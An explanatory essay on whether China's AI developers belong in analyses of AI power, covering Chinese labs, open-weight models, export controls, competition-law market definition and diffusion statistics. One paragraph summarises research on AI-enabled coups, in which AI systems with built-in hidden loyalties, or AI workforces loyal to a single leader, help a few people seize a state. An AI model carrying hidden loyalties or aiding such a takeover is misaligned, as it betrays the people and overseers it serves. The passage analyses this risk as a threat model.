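# Whether China's AI development should be counted in analyses of AI power, and what omitting it distorts

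## What AI power is, and who builds AI in China

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives influence to those who build it, sell what it runs on, use it or decide what others may do with it. Accounts of who holds this influence often name only American companies and the American and European regulators who check them. China has its own model developers, chipmakers and regulators, and writers on AI disagree about whether leaving them out matters. Some think American companies are the right focus because they lead, while others regard China as a second centre of AI power. Some also complain that Western writers constantly mention China, mostly as a rival, but seldom look at it closely. An analysis is Western-centred if it makes claims about the world but its actors, data or rules are almost all American, British or European.

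### One claim with and without China

A common claim of this kind is that a few companies control AI. American evidence seems to support it. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, uses share values from 30 June 2026. The ten largest companies on American stock exchanges were then all technology firms with major stakes in AI, and they made up 34% of the value of all US-listed shares. Adding five more firms, including the private model developers OpenAI and Anthropic, brings the figure to about 38%. At the end of 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly 63% of the world market for cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet).

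The same rough method gives a lower figure for China. Sixteen companies with large AI interests make up about 23% of the value of Chinese listed shares. But China has more organisations that publish very large models for anyone to download. Jernite and colleagues count 15 in China since the start of 2025, compared with 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere. Their count leaves out American developers that keep their large models to themselves, so it is weak evidence of who is ahead.

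Usage figures give a different result again. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. In its ranking for the third week of November 2026, seven of the ten most used models were Chinese and accounted for 89% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. One Chinese company, DeepSeek, accounted for 53.5%. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, popular with developers who shop around on price, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

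Whether the claim is accurate depends on what "control" refers to. It needs no correction for cloud computing, because the 63% is already a share of the world market, but it is wrong about the publishing of large models. A few companies do dominate OpenRouter, but the largest of them is not American.

### The four parts of AI power

AI power has no agreed definition. Here it means the ability to shape outcomes by building AI, supplying it, using it or setting rules for it. Building means making the most capable models. Supplying means providing inputs, above all chips and data centres, or finished models that others build on. Wide use of AI, across an economy or in other countries, is called diffusion. Rules include laws, licence terms and limits on trade.

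A country or company can be strong in one part of AI power and weak in another. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the second week of November, more than any other model and four times its own traffic two months earlier. But from 16 November, DeepSeek had to cap how long its free users could chat and how much they could use the service each day. OhmyNews attributes this to a shortage of chips and data centres. The European Union is the usual example of a different imbalance, because it writes far-reaching rules for AI but has few developers near the top.

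A claim such as "China is behind in AI" therefore needs to specify what China is behind in. It could mean that China is behind in building the best models, though measures of that gap vary widely, or that it is behind in the supply of advanced chips. Neither establishes who uses Chinese models or whose rules they follow.

### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because rankings can change within months. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026. By September it had slipped to ninth as newer American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a given level of capability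 and a Chinese model reaching it.

An AI model has a very large number of parameters, or weights, which are the numeric values it learnt during training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. For example, the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. With a closed model, customers send their requests to the developer's service, and the developer can cut them off.

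Moonshot, a Chinese company, sets rules for businesses abroad that use its newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone may use, alter and pass on the model. But a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, and products with over 100 million monthly users must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

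Compute is the chips and computing time used to train a model and run it for users. A larger model generally needs more of both, but developers have found ways around this. One is mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses only 71 billion of them for each token, according to company figures in Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

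Distillation and export controls come up in nearly every argument about China. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies everywhere do this, but the American complaint is that Chinese developers did it to American models through unauthorised access, which Beijing denies. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or access to them abroad. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI. The United States has blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*.

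### The main Chinese developers

Hangzhou-based DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. By November it had raised about 150 billion yuan in two rounds and was reportedly valued at just over 600 billion yuan (around US$90 billion). The new shareholders include the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom and the internet company Tencent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds an estimated 67%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. As of November 2026, DeepSeek's newest model was an update of V4.1-Flash dated 17 October (DeepSeek, 2025). V4-Pro had its general release in August.

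Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm HSG. Wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Moonshot may list in Hong Kong early in 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about US$50 billion. It is first dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company, because Beijing presses Chinese firms to give up such offshore structures before they go public. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the model's weights in early November.

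Zhipu, a listed company, uses the name Z.ai abroad, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that the company completed the financing in September, including about US$2 billion from a share placement. Z.ai announced its latest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The model runs 28 of its layers twice, which adds processing depth without adding parameters. Z.ai says this brings a model of about 750 billion parameters level with models of two to three trillion, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Z.ai had published no benchmark results to support this claim when Xataka wrote about the launch.

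Hong Kong-listed MiniMax followed in early December with M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. According to The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut*, the company calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained and stresses that it makes full use of Chinese chips.

The other developers are large companies with older businesses. Alibaba, a listed company best known for online shopping and cloud computing, builds the Qwen models, which Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) counts among the most widely downloaded open-weight families in the world. However, Stan (2026) reported on 16 November, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, that Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship, closed. Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max scored slightly higher than Anthropic's and OpenAI's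 models on a coding test, but Mint cautions that the scores have not been independently verified.

Tencent, also publicly listed, owns the messaging service WeChat. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November as one of the world's leading open-source models, and released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Unusually, Tencent admitted at the launch that Hy4 remains well short of the best closed models, especially on the hardest mathematics tests and long programming tasks, as IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布，号称首次跻身最强开源模型之列、为真实生产力而生* reports.

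ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, released its Doubao Seed 2.1 models on 23 June (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). When ByteDance opened its office assistant more widely to models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek on 12 November, they were still the only ByteDance models in it (IT之家, *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型，同步上线额度消耗倍率与限时优惠*). According to local media cited in City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*, co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff that ByteDance would not match the top American laboratories until 2029 or 2030, despite planned spending of up to US$70 billion over three years. Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and cars, published the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models in September (TechNode, 2026, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*).

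Huawei, which is not publicly traded, matters here mainly as a chipmaker. MiniMax tuned M4 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. MiniMax, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the chip has about 13% of the computing power and half the memory of Nvidia's GB300.

Ownership ties and access to model weights both bear on the claim that a few companies control AI. The 15 organisations listed are less separate than the count suggests, since Tencent holds shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot while building models that compete with theirs. American cloud companies have similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese laboratories used to release their models' weights while American ones sold access, but that division is blurring. Qwen4-Max is closed, and Chinese developers have also begun to delay releasing weights. Z.ai promises those of GLM-5.4 once it has finished its safety work, but Xataka found no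 date for that.

### Four ways of leaving China out

An analyst can leave China out in four ways, and the remedy differs for each.

An analysis can leave China out of its list of actors. Jernite and colleagues counted 27 organisations that publish very large open-weight models, and a survey that names only the American ones covers 4 of them. Adding the missing organisations corrects the list, provided that information about them exists.

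China is often missing from the data, sometimes even when researchers try to include it. Jernite and colleagues had to leave Huawei out of their 23% figure for China because they could find no defensible valuation for the company. The figure is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and readers who see it without this explanation can't tell.

Other analyses include China but leave out its reactions. A forecast may assume, for example, that a ban on chip sales fixes how much AI Chinese companies can train and run. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on 19 November that the Qwen team was already training its next generation of models on chips from Alibaba's own subsidiary T-Head. Qwen4-Max also uses nearly half the tokens per attempt on tests of multi-step work, so the same chips can serve about twice as many customers, as OhmyNews points out. Alibaba has not disclosed how much training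 it does on T-Head chips. Such measures may fall well short of making up for the ban, but a forecast that omits them assumes the ban's effect rather than estimating it.

Finally, an analysis can include China only as a threat. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, the same month his administration was accusing Chinese developers of copying American models. An analysis that relies on such remarks presents China as a rival but leaves out its companies, their owners and licence terms, and the Chinese government's own worries about AI. That month, The Korea Times reported, the head of China's state security ministry, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could bring cyberattacks, data leaks and mass-produced political rumours to China, and named Claude and GPT as models that make software flaws easier to find and exploit.

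## The case for analysing American companies alone

Some analysts leave China out deliberately. They accept that it has a large AI industry, but their subject is the power that companies have over people in Western democracies, and most of those companies are American. Western governments can regulate them, and these analysts think the companies bring up China mainly to avoid regulation. The best American models were also still ahead of the best Chinese ones on benchmarks in August 2026, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

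### Whom people depend on

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) take this approach in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They call on American policymakers and campaigners to act. The six companies they list as the market's key players are all American: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Brennan and colleagues are mostly concerned with people who cannot choose whether others use AI on them. Banks, employers and courts use automated systems, and the people they assess often can't see how the systems work or contest the result. Retailers use personal data to set individual prices. If banks, hospitals and schools all rent computing from one cloud provider, an outage could stop them all at once. AI start-ups depend on large companies too. After the US government proved in court that Google held an illegal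 monopoly in search, OpenAI offered to buy the Chrome browser. Brennan and colleagues conclude that start-ups can't reach enough customers without a large company's infrastructure.

Most of this power comes from supplying and using AI. A better model from DeepSeek doesn't help a rejected job applicant in Ohio appeal, so adding the company to the list of key players would change little. Consumers have also stayed with American products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had about 91% of usage among consumer models in 2026, up from about 85% a year earlier, according to the consultancy Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*.

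In *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess a more extreme risk, that a few people, or even one, could seize a state using AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could build hidden loyalties into a system, or a few officials could keep others from using the strongest systems. The most likely plotters are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

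That description would fit a Chinese leader with control of a Chinese laboratory equally well. It supports an American focus only if the leading projects are American, or if the question is specifically about a coup in Washington. But one of the proposed remedies does make Chinese companies less relevant. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and a Western government is unlikely to accept Chinese ones.

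### What a regulator can reach

A regulator can enforce its decisions only on companies it can fine or give orders to. In July 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had cases on Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI and Inflection, and on Amazon's dealings with Anthropic, according to a CMA press notice (2024). These companies are all American but do business in Britain. The CMA would find it much harder to alter Tencent's stake in DeepSeek.

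Legal authority over a company does not depend on its nationality, however. The British cases themselves concerned foreign companies, and a Chinese developer that sells subscriptions in France has to obey French and EU law. Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Revolut runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers, so a European regulator can give orders to Revolut but has little power over Z.ai, which made the model.

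Chinese authorities have the most control over Chinese companies, and some people in China want them to use it. In January 2026, former Chinese antitrust chief Wu Zhenguo called for guidelines against AI monopolies built on control of data, lock-in and closed-source systems, according to MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount* (2026).

The argument from reach is sound for deciding which companies a regulator should investigate, but the regulator must also know who competes with them. For example, the CMA can count DeepSeek as a competitor of OpenAI even though it can't break up DeepSeek.

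### China as an argument against regulation

American politicians and companies regularly cite China when they oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, traces the habit to the mid-2010s and attributes it mainly to people with a stake in the industry. They warned of an arms race when opposing a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. More recently, the same warning has been used to justify subsidies, public investment and export controls.

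Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* gives more examples. In May 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was through innovation, without European-style rules. A trade association, a lobbyist and a set of advertisements all cited China in arguing for a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. The law firm White & Case's *Eyes on AI* points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares a race for global dominance and provides for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations. Such claims were already common enough by February 2024 that Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, caricatured Big Tech executives who tell regulators that they are "handing the primacy to China".

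If the United States must be safely ahead of China before it regulates, and nobody says how far ahead is enough, companies can put off any rule indefinitely. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* calls this demand a "permanent cudgel" against slowing AI development. Looking at American companies alone removes this excuse, because whether a company has misused its customers' data, for example, doesn't depend on what DeepSeek is doing.

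This is a strong argument about accountability, but it does not show that Chinese competition is weak, since a company can benefit from a true claim. The rivalry does not always benefit American companies either. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that limits on chip exports have closed a large market to Nvidia and displeased Oracle. Its chapter on the rivalry with China presents the country as a slogan in American politics and a target of export controls, and does not name a single Chinese developer. A regulator who hears from OpenAI that Chinese competition is fierce could not use the chapter to check that claim.

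### The joint statement and the "GAMMA" companies

Competition authorities have to answer this question because they must establish who competes with whom before they can say a company has too much power. On 23 July 2024, the heads of four of them published a common position on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They were the European Commission's competition commissioner, the chief executive of the CMA, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice.

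The CMA's *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024) sets out three risks. A small number of companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need. Large digital companies could use their existing strength, such as control of the channels through which people get software, to dominate AI as well. Partnerships and investments between companies could let the largest ones neutralise possible competitors, though the statement accepts that some partnerships do no harm.

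The authorities also agreed on the principles that companies with market power should deal fairly with others, that AI products should work with one another as far as possible, and that customers should have a real choice of suppliers. None of this is binding, and the authorities stress that their legal powers differ and that each will make its own decisions.

The statement does not name any company or mention China. A law firm complains in a summary on JD Supra that the authorities do not specify which AI markets or companies they mean.

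Academic writers are more specific, using "GAMMA" for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, call the same five the "Big Tech Barons". Caffarra's "usual suspects" are these companies without Apple. Each of the five runs a group of connected services, and each new user brings in data that improves the services and attracts more users. Stucke and Ezrachi worry that the five will carry this advantage over into AI. They list Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral among the leading model developers.

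Stucke and Ezrachi limit their evidence of dominance in search, social networks and shopping to "the Western world". That limit is proper for those markets, but it less clearly suits AI models, which a developer in Berlin can download from Hangzhou as easily as from California.

### The missing rival

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, published *The Missing Rival* on its blog, Truth on the Market, in August 2026. The article objects that regulators treat the GAMMA companies, OpenAI and Anthropic as the ones to contain, and look only at their dealings with each other and with American and European partners. It argues that Chinese developers are one of the fastest-growing sources of competition but barely feature when authorities define markets or predict which companies will shut out others. It concludes that China "is missing from the case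 file".

The article lists regulators' actions on this basis: the EU has opened investigations and imposed emergency measures, Brazil has extended merger review to AI partnerships, and Italy has opened proceedings over Meta's integration of AI into WhatsApp. ICLE argues that regulators are acting on harms that are merely plausible, and that they may suppress the partnerships and integration through which AI companies compete.

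This description fits the CMA's cases better than the joint statement, which names nobody. The authorities wrote the statement in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. Leaving China out was easier to defend then than it is in 2026. Some work does include China. The academic article *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* compares the responses of regulators in the EU, the United States and China.

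Counting Chinese developers doesn't necessarily help the American company in a competition case. The Italian proceedings concern Meta's position as the owner of WhatsApp. A Chinese developer that wanted to offer its chatbot on WhatsApp would need Meta's permission like any other developer, and could also be harmed by Meta's power.

Supporters and opponents of antitrust action have drawn opposite conclusions from DeepSeek. Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, presents DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that a newcomer can do without the vast resources that supposedly protect large companies. He attacks Lina Khan, the FTC's chair until January 2025, for reading R1 as a sign that American companies were falling behind because they faced too little competition at home. But Jamison writes that DeepSeek reportedly exploited loopholes in American AI platforms. If so,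 R1 is weaker evidence that a newcomer can manage without the established companies.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years. The eight include newcomers from the United States and China. This supports ICLE's claim that competition is growing, but the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few suppliers dominate it.

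### Deciding who competes with whom

To measure a company's market power, a competition authority first has to define the market. It usually does this by imagining that one company controls every product in a proposed market, such as American AI models sold to software developers, and raises prices by 5%. If enough customers would switch to other products to make the increase unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow. The authority then adds the closest substitute, perhaps Chinese models, and repeats the test until the increase would be profitable. It uses the same test to decide which geographical areas the market covers.

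A supplier's profit margin determines how many customers have to leave before a price increase becomes unprofitable. If the margin is half the price, a 5% increase is profitable as long as sales fall by less than about 9%.

There is some evidence that Chinese and American models belong in one market, at least for cost-conscious businesses. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers from Silicon Valley to Europe switching to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model.

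This evidence needs care, because if American companies were already charging too much, customers might switch to inferior products that they would reject if American products were fairly priced. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case in which the maker of cellophane successfully argued that it competed with all other flexible wrapping. The price cuts are better evidence than the switching because they suggest that American suppliers felt the pressure, although competition among those suppliers may explain part of the cuts.

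Chinese developers' share depends heavily on how the market is defined. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* reports that their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from roughly 10% in early January 2026 to 36% in late April, but estimates that marketplaces like OpenRouter carry less than 10% of the world's tokens. On those figures, Chinese models used through these marketplaces handled less than 4% of the world's tokens. Among consumer chatbots, all those other than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a combined share of at most 9%, according to Fideres' figures. An authority could use any of these numbers, depending on whose choices it wants to protect.

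### An invented market with and without Chinese suppliers

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly therefore scores 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight.

In a hypothetical market, four American suppliers hold all the sales. Three Chinese suppliers then enter and take 10% each, and the American suppliers' shares shrink in proportion.

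| Supplier | Share before | Square | Share after | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American A | 40% | 1,600 | 28% | 784 |
| American B | 30% | 900 | 21% | 441 |
| American C | 20% | 400 | 14% | 196 |
| American D | 10% | 100 | 7% | 49 |
| Three Chinese suppliers | none | 0 | 10% each | 300 |
| **HHI** | | **3,000** | | **1,770** |

The 2023 US merger guidelines, which the FTC's new chairman kept in force in February 2025, classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Counting the Chinese suppliers moves the market from above that threshold to just below it.

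Counting the Chinese suppliers makes less practical difference than this suggests, because any merger in the seven-supplier market would still be presumed harmful. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two suppliers' shares. If C and D merge, the increase is 2 × 14 × 7, or 196, and the index reaches 1,966. The smallest possible increase, from a merger between D and a Chinese supplier, takes the index to 1,910.

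The result also depends on how many Chinese suppliers there are. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If thirty Chinese suppliers had 1% each, the index would be 1,500, and C and D could merge without crossing the threshold. But ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025), which opposes antitrust action against large American companies, claims that the Chinese Communist Party encourages or even forces companies to merge so that they gain market share abroad. If so, the case for counting Chinese developers as separate rivals is weaker. Treating the three in the example as one supplier with 30% gives an index of 2,370.

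Actual market shares can even reverse the result. DeepSeek had 53.5% of tokens on OpenRouter in the third week of November 2026, which alone adds 2,862 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If Chinese suppliers are counted, that market is highly concentrated and a Chinese company leads it.

### Customers and markets that Chinese suppliers don't reach

Some customers cannot use Chinese models because a law, a contract or an employer forbids it, and a market-wide average can hide their situation. Suppose half of the demand in the invented market comes from such customers. They have only the four American suppliers, at the original shares, so their index is still 3,000. All Chinese sales come from the other half, where each Chinese supplier has 20% and the index is 1,680. The index for the whole market remains 1,770. If American suppliers can charge the restricted customers more, an authority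 should treat those customers as a separate market, for which the American-only analysis is correct.

Chips and cloud computing are separate markets. Nvidia has up to 92% of the market for AI graphics processors, according to cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*. That share alone contributes up to 8,464 points, and no Chinese chipmaker sells enough abroad to make much difference. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63% at the end of 2024, which contributes at least 1,323 points however it is split among them, before counting other providers. Cheap Chinese models can bring these companies business, because customers without their own hardware have to rent it to run an open-weight model. Competition between models therefore does little to reduce the first risk in the joint statement, control of chips and computing power.

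Chinese rivals could also disappear quickly if the US government banned them. In a sign of political concern, several House committees are jointly investigating whether the US needs its own open-weight strategy, so that companies don't have to choose between expensive American models and Chinese ones, according to the consultancy Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. This is some way from a ban. If a ban came and the American suppliers regained their old shares, the index in the example would return to 3,000. A ban could also make it illegal for companies to use weights they had already downloaded.

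Those who want China counted can answer that a possible ban is a poor reason to ignore competition that is lowering prices now. It would also be odd for the government to break up American companies for lacking rivals that it had itself shut out. In a white paper, ICLE accepts that authorities can act too late as well as too early, but doubts that AI will follow the path of earlier digital platforms.

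Defenders of the American focus can answer that a merger lasts longer than a price war. An authority that approves a merger because of Chinese competition can't easily undo it if that competition goes away. Stucke and Ezrachi similarly find that keeping digital markets open to challengers is far easier than reopening them later.

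## The case that China is a second centre of AI power

People who regard China as a second centre of AI power are more interested in whose AI the world's offices, factories and governments use than in what companies can do to their customers and rivals, which is the subject of competition law. They argue that a country gains power by using and supplying AI as well as by building the best model, and that China uses and supplies too much AI for an analyst to leave it out.

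### The argument from use

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report by the American bank JPMorganChase, describes different strategies in the two countries. American companies and officials expect the most capable models to bring a lasting advantage, while China's leaders expect more from wide adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough for most work, and exports of complete AI systems to developing countries. The bank's analysts reason that a model 90% as capable as the best one, at a much lower price, will win most ordinary customers, whose data and feedback then help improve the next model. The analysts still put the United States ahead overall, most clearly in chips.

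The feedback step is doubtful for open-weight models, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send anything back to the developer. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, count this as a drawback of DeepSeek's strategy.

*China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) calls the Chinese approach "industrializing the use of AI" and attributes it to scarcity. Chinese developers have less capital, fewer advanced chips and less profitable customers at home than American ones, so they concentrate on cheap models, practical products and foreign markets. They also have lower costs, since an AI engineer in China earns about $57,000 a year. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026) puts the United States ahead in software and China ahead in AI for physical machines.

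### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

Much of this thinking draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who summarises his theory in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He separates a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through its economy, and argues that spreading matters more for general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These technologies keep improving for a long time and have uses in many industries, but they bring their full benefits only when those industries change how they work. Factory owners, for example, had to reorganise their plants to benefit fully from electric power.

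Inventing such a technology may give a country one profitable new industry, but using it throughout the economy makes overall growth slightly faster, which over several decades can make the country the leading power. Ding's main example is the period from 1870 to 1914. In his account, the United States grew faster than Britain and Germany because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every branch of industry, even though it did not dominate the great inventions in electricity and chemicals.

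The theory covers only part of AI power. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A government that wants to break into a rival's computers, for example, may need one very capable model, however few people use it. The theory also describes a slow process. Ding calls it a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades (South China Morning Post interview, reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA*, 2026), so a few months of usage figures can't show who is winning.

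Ding himself doubts that China is good at diffusion, and told The Wire China that the United States is better at it. He notes in his essay that over 85% of American companies used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to digital technology, 67 places below the United States. It also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Chinese censorship rules are hard to reconcile with models that can write about anything, and rules that keep data inside the country make it harder for small firms to use foreign cloud services.

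Some of this evidence is old, and most of it concerns earlier technologies. Cheap open-weight models have since lowered the cost of using a large model, which is one of the barriers Ding lists, but they don't reduce censorship or train people. Ding rejects the conclusion that China is winning, though some writers cite his theory to support it.

### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open-weight models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million.

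Developers often adapt a published model and publish the result, which is called a derivative. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026. A derivative is better evidence of interest than a download because somebody has spent time and compute on it. But Lambert and Brand include any derivative with more than five downloads, and many of these may have hardly any users.

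China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen family had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama models. About three quarters of all downloads in the study were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the Chinese models that make headlines have hundreds of billions or more. Among the largest models, those above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads. Some American models also do well for their size. After 180 days, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age.

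Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated software test that repeatedly fetches a small model adds to the total each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds only one. The figures also leave out other download sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, which probably makes the Chinese total too low.

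Lambert and Brand changed how they collected data just as China took the lead. Until July 2025 they used records from Hugging Face and removed suspicious spikes. For later months they added unfiltered totals from the public website. China's lead grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, so nearly all of it comes from the unfiltered data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicate downloads, and warns that the public figures are less precise. Unfiltered counting raises the American totals too, and derivative models show the same trend, so China probably did overtake the United States, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

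### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers show more clearly who uses the models, because authors usually report what they used and where they work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and trained software to distinguish models that researchers had used from those they only mentioned. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The software made this distinction correctly in about 89% of test cases.

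Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, since their authors had to choose one. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the share using Qwen rose to 22%. Chinese families made up about 60% of the open-weight models in the 2026 papers.

However, much of this use was in China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 37.1% of papers, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the latter group, open-weight models from elsewhere were twice as common as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. Scientists are not typical customers, and papers appear months after the work, but the study measures actual use. It suggests that much of the global rise in the use of Chinese models happened within China. Even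 so, a 9.2% share elsewhere is too large to leave out of a survey of the models scientists use.

### Token shares and prices

OpenRouter's figures are more informative than download counts because they record what developers run. Chinese models had between 6% and 13% of use there in February 2026, according to CNBC figures in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. By the week of 5 to 11 October, their share had risen to about 48%, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

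Global Times reports a far bigger lead for the same October week, with 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. But these figures add up to only 106 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens. The newspaper probably counted only the models near the top of the ranking, where Chinese ones are concentrated, and so missed most American use.

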